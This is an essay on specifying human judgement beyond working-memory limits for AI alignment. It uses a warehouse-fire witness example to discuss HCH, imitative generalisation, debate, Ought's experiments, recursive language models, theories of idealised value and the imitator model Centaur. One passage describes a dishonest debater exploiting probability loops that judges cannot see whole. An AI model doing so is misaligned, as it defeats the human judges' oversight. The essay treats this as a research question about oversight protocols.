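Summaries can lose the details that matter. "Several witnesses mention a van, an alarm and a power cut" is a fair summary of many statements, but it leaves out the order. Someone summarising statement 212 has no reason to keep its passing remark about a neighbour unless they know that thirty people elsewhere in the file describe the same van.

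The reader at the top could ask a second round of questions, including what they have overlooked, which Christiano lists among the uses of the oracle. This would help if the person can think of rumours when given a whole day to look for flaws in the evidence. But every copy is the same person, so if it never occurs to them that witnesses who agree might have talked to each other, it may not occur to any of the billion copies.

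### Learning the prior

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, starts from a different problem. A neural network trained on a set of past cases, D, may extend the pattern to new cases, D*, in a way no sensible person would. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, for example, the network might label any dog on a white background a husky. A person would do better, but D may contain billions of cases, too many for anyone to learn from directly.

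Christiano's proposal is to look for a text, Z, which is a few pages long and contains whatever background a person needs to predict the cases well. Each case consists of some information, x, and an outcome, y. A person reads Z, takes it as true, looks at one x, and says how likely each possible y is. A model, f, learns to imitate these predictions. The person also judges how plausible Z was before anyone looked at the data, which gives Prior(Z). The best text, Z*, is the one that maximises

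log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z),

where the sum covers every case in D. People then use Z* to predict a sample of the new cases, and a model learns from those predictions to handle the rest. Researchers also call this approach imitative generalisation, because the model imitates the way people extend what they know to new cases.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. If the outcomes are independent given Z, Z* is the text the person would consider most probable after taking account of all the data and reasoning perfectly from their own judgements, even though nobody has to think about more than one case at a time.

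In the fire example, x is who a witness was and where they stood, and y is what they said. The reader compares two texts that seem equally plausible at the start. The "eyewitness" text says that most of the witnesses saw the van themselves, and the "rumour" text says that the neighbour saw it and told most of the others. Suppose the reader thinks the remark in statement 212 had a 1% chance of appearing if the eyewitness text is true and a 20% chance if the rumour text is true. The remark then favours the rumour text by a factor of 20. Suppose also that five witnesses mention the broken tail light, and that each had a 10% chance of mentioning it if the eyewitness text is true but only a 2% chance if the rumour text is true, because the neighbour saw the van from the front. Each mention favours the eyewitness text by a factor of 5, so the five together favour it by a factor of 3,125. If everything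 else fits both texts equally well, the eyewitness text ends up about 156 times as probable as the rumour text.

But perhaps one of the five noticed the tail light and told the other four. Their statements then count as one piece of evidence, worth a factor of 5 instead of 3,125, and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the rumour text. Judging statements one at a time gives the right result only if Z describes every important link between them, including who told whom.

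The contradiction among three statements raises the same difficulty. Any text that puts the van, the alarm and the power cut in a definite order makes at least one of the statements false. If the reader assumes that witnesses never make mistakes, every such text gets a probability of zero, which exposes the contradiction without anyone comparing two statements. But a text that doesn't mention the order would hide it. The reader might give each statement a 50% chance, for a combined probability of 12.5%, when the probability that all three are correct is zero.

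### When the background text is too long to read

A text covering every important link among 400 statements might be too long for anyone to keep in mind, and one summarizing billions of cases certainly would be. Christiano suggested that such a text, Z, could be as large as a library. Two AI systems could debate what to predict about x, assuming everything in Z is true, and quote short passages to a human judge. Nobody would have to write Z out, because another model could produce any part of it on request. Christiano preferred a tree, in which each complicated object is explained by slightly simpler ones until a person can read the result.

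In a later reply to the commenter jon_crescent, Christiano reported having "generally moved away from that kind of perspective". Christiano now expected Z to be about as large as the neural network it had to compete with, and probably to look a lot like the network's parameters, which people can't read. For the time being, Christiano was considering a person with plenty of time to study Z in detail, and planned to deal with ordinary limits later. This person is again idealised, but has more time instead of more working memory.

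A person who could use a very long text to make predictions would still have to judge how plausible the whole text was. Irving tentatively argues in *Learning the smooth prior* that this becomes difficult when the text contains many similar statements, because the person has to work out how likely they are to all be true. Suppose four sentences say, in slightly different words, that huskies are big fluffy dogs resembling wolves, a fifth says that tomatoes are usually red, and each has a 90% chance of being true. The four husky sentences also have about a 90% chance of all being true, because they make nearly the same claim, and all five have about an 81% chance. Someone who treated the five sentences as independent would get 59%. A neural network can produce endless sentences in between any two others, so groups of related sentences have no clear boundaries.

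People usually cope by considering a few statements at a time. Irving therefore asks whether the probability of the whole text might follow from the probabilities of small groups of n statements, which he calls the n-way assumption. It isn't true in general. Suppose the warehouse gate had a 50% chance of being open and the alarm had an independent 50% chance of being on. One text says that the gate was open, that the alarm was on, and that these two claims are either both true or both false. Another makes the same first two claims but adds that exactly one of them is true. In both texts, each claim has a probability of 50% and each pair of claims has a probability of 25%. But the first text as a whole has a probability of 25%, and the second has a probability of zero.

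Irving also imagines a very long closed loop of related statements. If a debate can cover only part of the loop, a dishonest debater could always claim that the part under discussion is highly probable, even when the probabilities are inconsistent around the whole loop. The three statements about the van are a tiny example of such a loop.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that ordinary debate could handle the problem. Two debaters who disagree about the probability of a long text could split it in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. Irving replied that this seemed to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2, since the judge would only ever consider one or two statements. Shah answered that the judge would have to decide how probable the last sentence is given the rest of the text. A person can't do that immediately,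 so it would take further debate, but Shah thought this no harder than debating any question about a large body of material. Irving took the lack of a known method as evidence that there may not be one, or at least that finding it would take work.

For claims about timing, Shah's approach works. Suppose 64 statements form a loop that puts an event before itself. An honest debater can say that the first 32 put the van before the power cut and the other 32 put the power cut before the van. The opponent has to deny one of these claims, and after six rounds of splitting, the argument is about a single statement that the judge can read. Nothing relevant is lost when each half is summarized in one claim. Probabilities are harder to summarize. If each link in a chain is 90% likely, the chance that two links both hold is at least 80%, but the chance that ten all hold could be zero. The judge would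 need to know how the links depend on each other, and Irving doubted that anyone could present that in a small space.

Evan Hubinger, who published the discussion, suggested letting debaters point out when an opponent would have given an incompatible answer to another question. This would catch some contradictions that don't appear within any single debate. He acknowledged that in a related scheme called market making, a contradiction would still survive if it were spread across too many answers to show to a person.

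### Experiments with people

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve hard intellectual problems by splitting them into small, self-contained parts. The research organisation Ought ran several experiments on it. In one, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles that would have taken one person an estimated 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes before handing over notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. They started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total.

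On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people, none of whom found it in their ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read what others had tried. Progress was easiest when someone had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

This is weak evidence against factored cognition, because the players were inexperienced and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The players also worked in sequence and could see everything, whereas a copy in HCH sees only one part. Ought built other tools for dividing questions that way. Its *Factored Cognition* lists one, Mosaic, which lets people divide questions repeatedly and pass on pointers.

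An experiment on film reviews came closer to judging testimony (Ought 2020). An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The procedure accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely enough.

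Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. With the main claim alone, judges did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the procedure accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the acceptance rule after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% or 55% under other reasonable rules. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

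The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations, which called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", seemed to fit. The review as a whole showed that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Another review described a woman's troubles in a way that favoured the film, though no single sentence conveyed much about its quality. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 cases in which the procedure rejected a true claim.

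A reader who judged the fire witnesses partly by their tone, or by how well their small details fitted together, would face the same problem. After reading a whole statement, they might recognize that the witness was repeating a story, but be unable to justify this to a copy who saw only a quotation. Ought expected larger trees of argument to help, which is plausible, but its experiment didn't test any with more than two levels.

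### Experiments with language models

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used language models to summarise whole novels, although the models could take in only about 2,048 tokens at once. A model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. It was also given earlier summaries from the same level as context. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between its attempts, without needing to read the book.

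The final summaries were usually sensible, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or failed to grasp the wider context. One version of the model, trained only to copy human examples, summarized Barack Obama's memoir. After repeated condensing, its summary still mentioned that a woman called Laura had breast cancer, but didn't explain who she was or why this mattered.

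Newer systems keep the original text available. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text in a programming environment and showed the model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model could write code to search the text, divide it, and call a language model on any piece. One test asked questions whose answers depended on nearly every pair of entries in a list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, although the whole list fitted in its context window. It scored 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three nested levels.

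A system that summarised the text whenever its context window filled up also scored 0.1, but this isn't a fair test of summarising because the list was short enough that the system probably never had to do it. The recursive system's success makes sense if a model can classify each entry separately and leave the pairing to ordinary code, much as a reader can list claims about timing and then cross out events mechanically. Comparing witnesses' credibility is harder to divide up like this, because how much weight one statement deserves may depend on many others.

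Adding levels doesn't always help. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on the test of pairs was 23 with one level of calls and 21 with three. On questions about computer programs, its score fell from 66 with no calls to 44 with three levels, because the model often made errors in its code and the calls repeated them. Results also depended on how a model first divided a problem. In a test of long chains of reasoning, Zhang and colleagues found that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 39% of problems by itself, 51% with recursive calls, and 66% with calls and hints on how to divide the problem. But on the mathematical problems, recursive calls without hints reduced its success rate from 26% to 6%.

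*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a useful way to compare such procedures. At each step, a rule determines which part of the accumulated text the model is given. A recursive model is given only the current subproblem, and the parent problem receives only the answer. Other rules might supply the most recent text, relevant passages or a compressed version. By this description, the recursive model is in the position of the reader at the top of HCH, who learns that two groups of statements are each consistent but not what they imply about each other. It will miss the contradiction about the van unless the answers it requests include the order of events.

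These tests measured whether the models got the right answers, not whether dividing a problem gives the answer a person would have reached by thinking about it as a whole. When judging the witnesses' credibility, the two answers could differ even if every copy did its job perfectly.

### Whether this is still the original question

Christiano called HCH the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. Christiano later said that it isn't really clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way of making the idea concrete. If so, it would be unfair to fault HCH for not matching the verdict of a reader with unlimited memory or time, since there may be no definite verdict to match, and any precise definition of a vague idea has to settle some cases the idea left open.

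HCH also keeps much of the enlarged reader's appeal. Every step is the person's own judgement, made with their present values and standards of evidence, and since nobody's memory grows, memory growth can't change those standards. HCH can even reveal something about a person that their ordinary verdicts hide. Suppose copies of Reader A, who can hold only four items, and of Reader B, who ignores dull evidence, worked through all ten items in small groups. A's copies would reject the account and B's would accept it. As with paper, this works only because each item has a fixed weight.

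HCH is arguably a different question because nobody in it ever considers the whole file. With all thirty reports of the van in mind, the enlarged reader might notice how naturally they differ, or that a phrase keeps recurring. The reader at the top of HCH learns that there are thirty reports and that twenty come from people who knew the neighbour. That reader judges from a well-organised summary, and people don't always respond to a summary as they would to the evidence itself. Christiano made a related point about the person who thinks for 10,000 years. We tend to assume that this person would keep caring about what they care about now, but we need an argument that a vast organisation of their copies would serve the same aims.

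This difference is harmless when judging consistency, because the enlarged reader and HCH can use the same list of claims and reach the same answer. When judging credibility, HCH seems to replace the question with a different one, though the replacement may be worth having. A good court also relies on people who each examine part of the evidence, and we don't defend its verdict by saying that a single judge with a huge memory would have agreed. Similarly, an engineer who chose HCH as an imitation target would have to argue that it is a good way to decide whom to believe.

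HCH still requires choices about time, questions and levels, and smaller matters such as whether the copies know they are copies. Some of these choices might change the verdict on the fire, just as the choice between more slots and larger chunks might. Nobody can give a reader four hundred slots, but engineers can test different versions of HCH, at least on a small scale, by giving real readers an hour or a day, or five questions or ten, and checking whether the verdict changes.

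## Judgements about what is valuable

Suppose the reader believes the account of the fire and now has to decide what penalty the culprit deserves. Some witnesses report that the warehouse owner had withheld the culprit's wages for months. Others describe the injuries of a night watchman who was asleep inside. Unlike with consistency, there may be no independent fact to check the answer of a reader with enlarged working memory against. Some philosophers respond that a judgement of value is correct because a suitably improved person would make it.

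### An observer who can picture everything

The best-known version is Roderick Firth's, from 1952. Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means saying that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to an overview from the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all the relevant ones at once, has no personal stake in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would have made the definition circular.

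Firth called the ability to picture all the relevant facts at once omnipercipience, and it is very close to unlimited working memory. But a reader who gained such a memory would not necessarily be an ideal observer. A reader whose father was a night watchman would probably still feel for the watchman, whereas Firth's observer has no such ties.

Ideal observers might also disagree. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's view that if they agreed on only some moral issues, ideal observer theory would lie between objectivism and relativism. For example, they might all think that a culprit deserves more than a small fine, while some favour two years in prison and others six.

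Firth accepted that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that people then can't tell how the observer would react and have no clear reason to care. He instead develops Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, a well-informed person with no connection to either side. People learn to imagine this spectator by judging others and finding that others judge them. The reader would consider the fire from the culprit's position and the watchman's, then decide as a third person would. This requires fairness more than superhuman powers, although being well informed about 400 statements takes more memory than anyone has.

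In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) thinks we can often know what even an all-knowing observer would approve of. Just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to navigate by echoes, we can learn how an ideal observer would likely react from well-informed and admirable people. This seems right for easy cases, since hardly anyone doubts that starting a fire for fun is worse than starting one after months without pay. But admirable people disagree about how much worse it is, and the length of the prison sentence depends on that.

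### Why lives are hard to compare

A related group of theories, called full-information accounts, concerns what is good for a particular person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Because of cases like this, the philosopher Richard Brandt based a person's good on what they would want if fully informed. Peter Railton later proposed a more complicated version.

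These accounts matter for the penalty because the reader has to judge how bad prison would be for the culprit and how bad the injury has been for the watchman, and both judgements involve comparing lives. The accounts don't cover what anyone deserves.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author explain on the forum LessWrong, the argument depends on the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

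Suppose the fully informed person lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all. If they have already lived through a five-year prison sentence and the years after it, they will begin the next sentence knowing that people recover. The culprit wouldn't know that, and not knowing might be the worst part. The order of the lives therefore affects what each one is like. Three lives can be ordered in six ways and ten lives in more than three and a half million, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any of these orders.

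Sobel considered erasing the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, so that each life would feel as it does to someone who has known nothing else. But the person has to compare the lives after the memories return, and suddenly remembering a hopeless year among dozens of happier lives is very different from living through it. They would then have an outlook they had in none of those lives, and might misjudge them all. Sobel added that the process might drive the person insane, or make ordinary life seem so poor by comparison that they would think their original self better off dead.

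The remaining possibility is to experience all the lives together. According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Sobel and Connie Rosati thought this impossible because experiencing an event from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one. A larger working memory doesn't obviously help. It would let the reader keep in mind that a first sentence feels endless and that a fifth feels routine, but not feel both at once. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general conclusion that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

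Even someone who managed the comparison would not have a single answer, because people's outlooks change. The fully informed version of the reader at 30 might recommend a different penalty from the fully informed version at 60.

### Whether the informed person still speaks for the original

Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a different problem. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati held that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. A fully informed version of a person would need empathy to understand how the person's blunt remarks hurt their friends. If the actual person has no empathy, they may see no reason to care what the informed version wants. Norlin compares them to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would.

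Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could appreciate very different lives and still have a personality on which to base a choice between them. A person can compare peach and liquorice ice cream by trying both, without changing much, but fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of deliberate insensitivity. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

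The enlarged reader faces a milder version of Rosati's first problem. If holding every statement in mind makes them feel the watchman's pain more sharply than ever before, the harsher sentence they give may express a new sensitivity instead of their old standards. Whether that is a distortion or an improvement is a question of value. Shemmer notes that Rosati was willing to give the informed person authority if that person still addressed the concerns that led the actual person to seek a wider view. The reader wanted a larger memory so that they would not overlook anything. They might therefore accept a harsher sentence that resulted from remembering the injuries, but not one that resulted from losing interest in the unpaid wages.

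### Replies from defenders

Railton asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want, making the informed self an adviser. This fixes some simple problems. For example, a fully informed person doesn't want to look up the time of a film, because they already know it, but they can still advise the actual person to look it up. The same change helped with the conditional fallacy, where the enlarged reader advised the real one to consult a colleague.

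Shemmer objects that the informed self, as adviser, needs standards for giving advice. If the adviser wants leisure for themselves and hard work for the actual person, that may show only that the adviser is unkind. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, since benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer suggests the weaker requirement that the adviser be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust.

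Other defenders accept a less perfect adviser. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern argues that Sobel's objections lose their force if the adviser is allowed to make mistakes, and describes several related replies. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time and giving them points, which should rank them accurately enough, if not with perfect precision. Anton Tupa argued that the adviser can judge a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it. Real judges do something like this when they sentence people to prison without having been there themselves.

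Gerald Beaulieu's reply, as gwern reports it, is that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate conflicting viewpoints. Memory may be enough if appreciating a viewpoint means remembering in detail what it was like, but someone can remember exactly how much a childhood friendship mattered and still not care about it now. In his thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu also answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among their present motives. An insensitive reader who wishes they were kinder would then have a reason to listen to a kinder adviser.

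Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require full information, and that a theory could instead be based on what someone would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. The adviser would then still be recognisably human. This approach is less useful for the 400 statements, because it depends on the reader's capabilities, which include how much they can consider at once.

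### Galaxy Joe

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined being advised by "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something that Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. The best explanation galaxy Joe can give is that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien whose values no longer have anything to do with Carlsmith's.

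The question is harder because people's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits of thought. If people stored their values in one place, like a robot with "maximise paperclips" written in a particular part of its code, engineers could enlarge everything else and leave the values alone, much as He and Wu replaced their system's memory without changing its controller. Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding which improved version of a person should count.

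We could choose a procedure, such as giving the person all the facts, without consulting their attitudes. This would correct someone who loves a "puppy" that is really an unconscious robot. But it wouldn't settle how someone with conflicting values should weigh them. The reader could know everything about the fire and still not know how far unpaid wages excuse it. The order in which people learn things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who would become an egoist by reading it can't tell from the facts alone whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt them.

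Using the procedure the person already favours respects their standards. The reader might think, for example, that people should decide on penalties calmly and after hearing both sides. But people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and their preferences might depend on something irrelevant, such as what they had for breakfast. This approach also puts those preferences beyond criticism, even when the person might have good reason to criticise them. If calm reflection led the reader to stop caring about the watchman altogether, they could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with reflecting so calmly.

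Asking which procedure the person would favour after improvement is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what the improved person would favour. The improved person's approval of how they were improved isn't enough, since if someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, the new Carlsmith would probably be grateful. Further checks can always be added, with no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of a person reflect for a thousand years, a hundred copies reflecting for a billion years could presumably catch more mistakes. Choosing the number of levels in HCH raises a similar problem.

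Carlsmith concludes that improved selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities, and that people have to decide for themselves which of them to trust. Improved selves can be useful without agreeing about everything. If almost none of a person's plausible improved selves want to spend their lives eating bricks, that is a good reason not to. Carlsmith finds it easier to trust an imagined ghost who can go anywhere and has unlimited patience but can't understand anything that Carlsmith couldn't. A reader with room for 400 statements, and otherwise the same mind, is more like the ghost than like galaxy Joe. They can see more at once, but the actual reader could also understand each thing they see.

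### Too many ideal selves

Horne argued in 2022 that idealising a person produces many ideal selves. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants good health, friends and interesting work, and cares deeply about the environment. With full information and consistent values, Greenie could become a marine biologist, a conservationist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist. The conservationist would be horrified by the eco-terrorist, who would despise the conservationist. Both are still ideal versions of Greenie, because both are fully informed and have consistent values.

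We might pick the ideal self who is most like the actual person. Horne replies that several ideal selves could be equally similar, and that the actual person's mistakes were the reason for idealising.

Another possibility is to let the ideal selves vote. crazy88 and the co-author describe a similar parliament, whose members are versions of the person from different starting times and paths of development, who can also trade votes. They argue that it avoids Sobel's objections about changing outlooks and erased memories, though no member would have lived every life. But the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose nine enlarged readers rank three sentences for the culprit:

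| Number of readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | five years | three years | one year |
| 3 | one year | three years | five years |
| 2 | three years | one year | five years |

If only first choices count, five years wins with four votes. If each reader gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, three years wins with 11 points, against eight for each of the others. Horne expects that some voting rule could overcome the technical problems, but thinks the calculations would be so complicated that actual people could not work out what they should do, and might not be moved by the result.

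Horne's own solution is to treat as a kind of trustee the ideal self that the actual person would choose if they knew about all of them. The person should then do what this trustee would want them to do. Since every candidate is equally informed and consistent, Horne sees nothing wrong with leaving the choice to the actual person. People already do something similar when they turn down a job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it.

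This brings back the problem of working memory. Greenie has to survey every ideal self before choosing, and an ordinary person can't keep more than a few in mind. If we enlarge Greenie's memory, the choice might depend on how we do it. Horne accepts that the solution works only if the person would make a definite choice. The solution also seems better suited to choosing a career than a penalty. Greenie is free to decide who to be, but a reader who could become either a merciful or a severe judge can't settle how long someone else should spend in prison by deciding which judge they would rather be.

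### Spread, muddle and distance

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Crazy88 and a co-author point out that the proposal is meant as a practical way to find out what people value, not as a definition of value, so it can tolerate some errors. Yudkowsky named three things that can go wrong when we extrapolate someone's wishes: spread (unpredictability in the result), muddle (conflict within the person's wishes) and distance (how far the result lies from anything the person could now grasp).

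Suppose we could extrapolate the reader's view of the penalty a hundred times, changing only the order in which they learned about the case. If 40 of the resulting readers chose two years and 60 chose six, there would be a lot of spread.

Muddle can occur even if all hundred are alike. Each might believe both that people who suffer serious injustice deserve leniency and that nobody deserves leniency for endangering a stranger. They would then feel that they had wronged the watchman if they settled on two years and the culprit if they settled on six, and running the extrapolation another hundred times would not resolve the conflict.

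More working memory could make someone's judgements vary less but leave the person conflicted. An ordinary reader might favour leniency after reading about the wages and severity after reading about the injuries, because they rarely have both in mind. With the whole file in mind, the order of reading would matter less, but the reader would have to face a conflict between principles that they had never noticed. They might resolve it by thinking of a better principle, or they might not resolve it.

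Distance is a separate problem, because a verdict can be perfectly predictable and free of conflict but still incomprehensible to the actual person. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer describes an extreme case in which a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. The council decides to send some of the ants travelling at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. The ants understand none of this, and Conitzer doubts that the question of what they would want has a meaningful answer.

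With 400 statements, the distance need not be large. The enlarged reader might say that the culprit deserves three years because the owner's conduct was worse than any single statement suggests, and then go through the relevant statements a few at a time. If the actual reader could follow each step, or trust a colleague who had followed them all, the explanation would meet Shemmer's requirement that advice be justifiable. If the explanation depended on a new concept of desert that required holding hundreds of facts in mind at once, the actual reader would be in much the same position as Carlsmith with galaxy Joe.

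Yudkowsky wanted to act on people's extrapolated wishes where they converge and are coherent. In the fire case, that might rule out a small fine and a life sentence without settling whether the sentence should be two years or six. An engineer could train a system to stay within that range, but would need some other basis for choosing a particular sentence.

### What a moral realist would say

A moral realist thinks there is a fact about what the culprit deserves that doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude. Three years could be the right sentence even if every reader with unlimited working memory said six. Their verdict would be evidence about the right sentence, but wouldn't make it right.

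This gives the realist a straightforward reason to idealise. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by a commenter on gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, compares it to checking that a watch's batteries are charged. We check because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery might make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with weak batteries. Similarly, a realist can say that a larger memory helps because it stops the reader from overlooking facts that affect what the culprit deserves, and can prefer whichever specification makes mistakes least likely. Someone who thinks that the reader's verdict makes the penalty right can't give that reason. They could reply that a reader with all the facts at least has nothing left to learn about the world, but that leaves open how the reader should use those facts.

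Realism would not make J_m(x) determinate. Suppose the reader would say two years if given more slots and six if given larger chunks. Under realism, at least one of those penalties must be wrong, but there would still be no single answer to what the reader would conclude with more memory. An engineer who accepted realism might reasonably stop trying to imitate the reader and aim for the right penalty instead.

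It would then be hard to tell which enlarged readers to trust. We could test their judgements of consistency on small sets of statements and check the answers ourselves. But we can test their judgements about penalties only on cases where we already have an opinion, and that opinion may be wrong. If readers who gained memory in different ways all arrived at three years, a realist might take that as a good sign. But they all began as the same person, so they might only be repeating that person's mistake, just as twenty witnesses might agree about the van because they all heard about it from the neighbour.

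## What systems trained to imitate people do beyond human memory span

A language model with a large enough context window can process all 400 witness statements at once. An engineer might therefore train a model on the real reader's verdicts about small files and see what verdict it gives on the large one, without deciding which enlarged version of the reader to trust. But the reader's verdicts on small files are compatible with many verdicts on a large one, so we need to know why the model would produce one rather than another.

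### Two imitators that fit the same examples

Suppose the engineer records the reader's verdicts on thousands of files, each with one to four statements. Every statement either supports the account or counts against it, and the reader always believes the account if more statements support it than count against it. One imitator learns to count all the statements in a file, and another learns to count only the last four. Both give the same verdict on every file in the training data. In the fire file, suppose 250 statements support the account and 150 count against it, but three of the last four count against it. The imitator that counts every statement accepts the account, and the other rejects it.

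More examples of the same kind would not help. Engineers usually train an imitator f by adjusting it to reduce

L(f) = −Σ log f(y|x),

where x is a file, y is the verdict the reader gave, and f(y|x) is the probability that f gives to that verdict. The sum covers only files the reader has judged. If two imitators give the same probabilities for all of those, L is the same for both, however much they differ elsewhere. Readers A and B raised the same problem for someone trying to understand an actual person. The engineer can't leave the problem open, because the finished system will extend the examples in one way or another.

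The engineer could also record the reader's verdicts on files of 400 statements. These verdicts would rule out some imitators, but they would favour those that copy the reader's lapses, such as forgetting the remark about the neighbour. The verdicts would also still be examples of J_4(x), not of J_m(x) for a much larger m.

Because the data don't settle what a system does beyond human memory span, in practice this depends on the system's design and any earlier training. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process each word by taking a weighted average of their representations of all earlier words in the context window. As Oh and Linzen point out, nothing in this process makes earlier words fade with time. A transformer could easily learn to count every statement, while a network with a fading memory would more easily learn to count the last few.

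### Centaur and the long lists of digits

The best-known attempt at a general imitator of people is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on more specialised examples. These came from Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. A text for each session described the instructions, what the participant saw and what they did, and the model learned to predict the participant's responses. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number.

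Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. It gave an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama when an experiment had a new cover story, when it offered three options instead of two, and when it tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

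In most of these tests, Centaur was given the participant's real responses so far and only had to predict the next one. To see whether it would behave like a person without this help, Binz and colleagues fed its own responses back to it in three experiments. Two involved choosing between options with uncertain rewards, and one involved predicting other players' moves in simple games. None of the three measured how much a person can remember.

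Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has none of the most basic limits on human thinking, such as digit span. Centaur had predicted people's responses in a digit-span experiment better than a specialised model did, but it showed no human-like limit when the critics changed the length of the lists.

Accounts of this result give different figures. Peters, in lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh course *Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), reports that Centaur can retain lists of up to 64 digits perfectly. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story reposted on the website Kritik Bakis, gives 256. Bowers (2025) wrote on social media that Centaur was "sometimes repeating 256 digits perfectly". Most likely, Centaur was reliable up to 64 digits and occasionally managed 256.

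Peters adds that the critics instructed the model to have perfect memory. If they gave that instruction with the long lists, Centaur may have repeated the lists because it was following the instruction. They probably tested the instruction separately, since Bowers attributes the result to the length of the lists, and Bowers and colleagues mention both simple changes to experiments and "absurd instructions". A person told to have perfect memory would still forget most of a list of 64 digits, so a good imitator would fail with or without the instruction. But only a test without the instruction can show that Centaur lacks a human memory limit by default.

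According to Peters, Centaur either remembered a whole list or forgot it, while people usually remember part of a list that is too long for them. This suggests that Centaur was copying text, which language models can do before any fine-tuning. A digit-span test normally stops soon after the participant starts failing, so it produces no examples of people attempting 64 digits. Centaur could therefore fit the human data closely and still copy much longer lists, just as the imitator that counts every statement fits the reader's verdicts on small files.

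### The defence of Centaur

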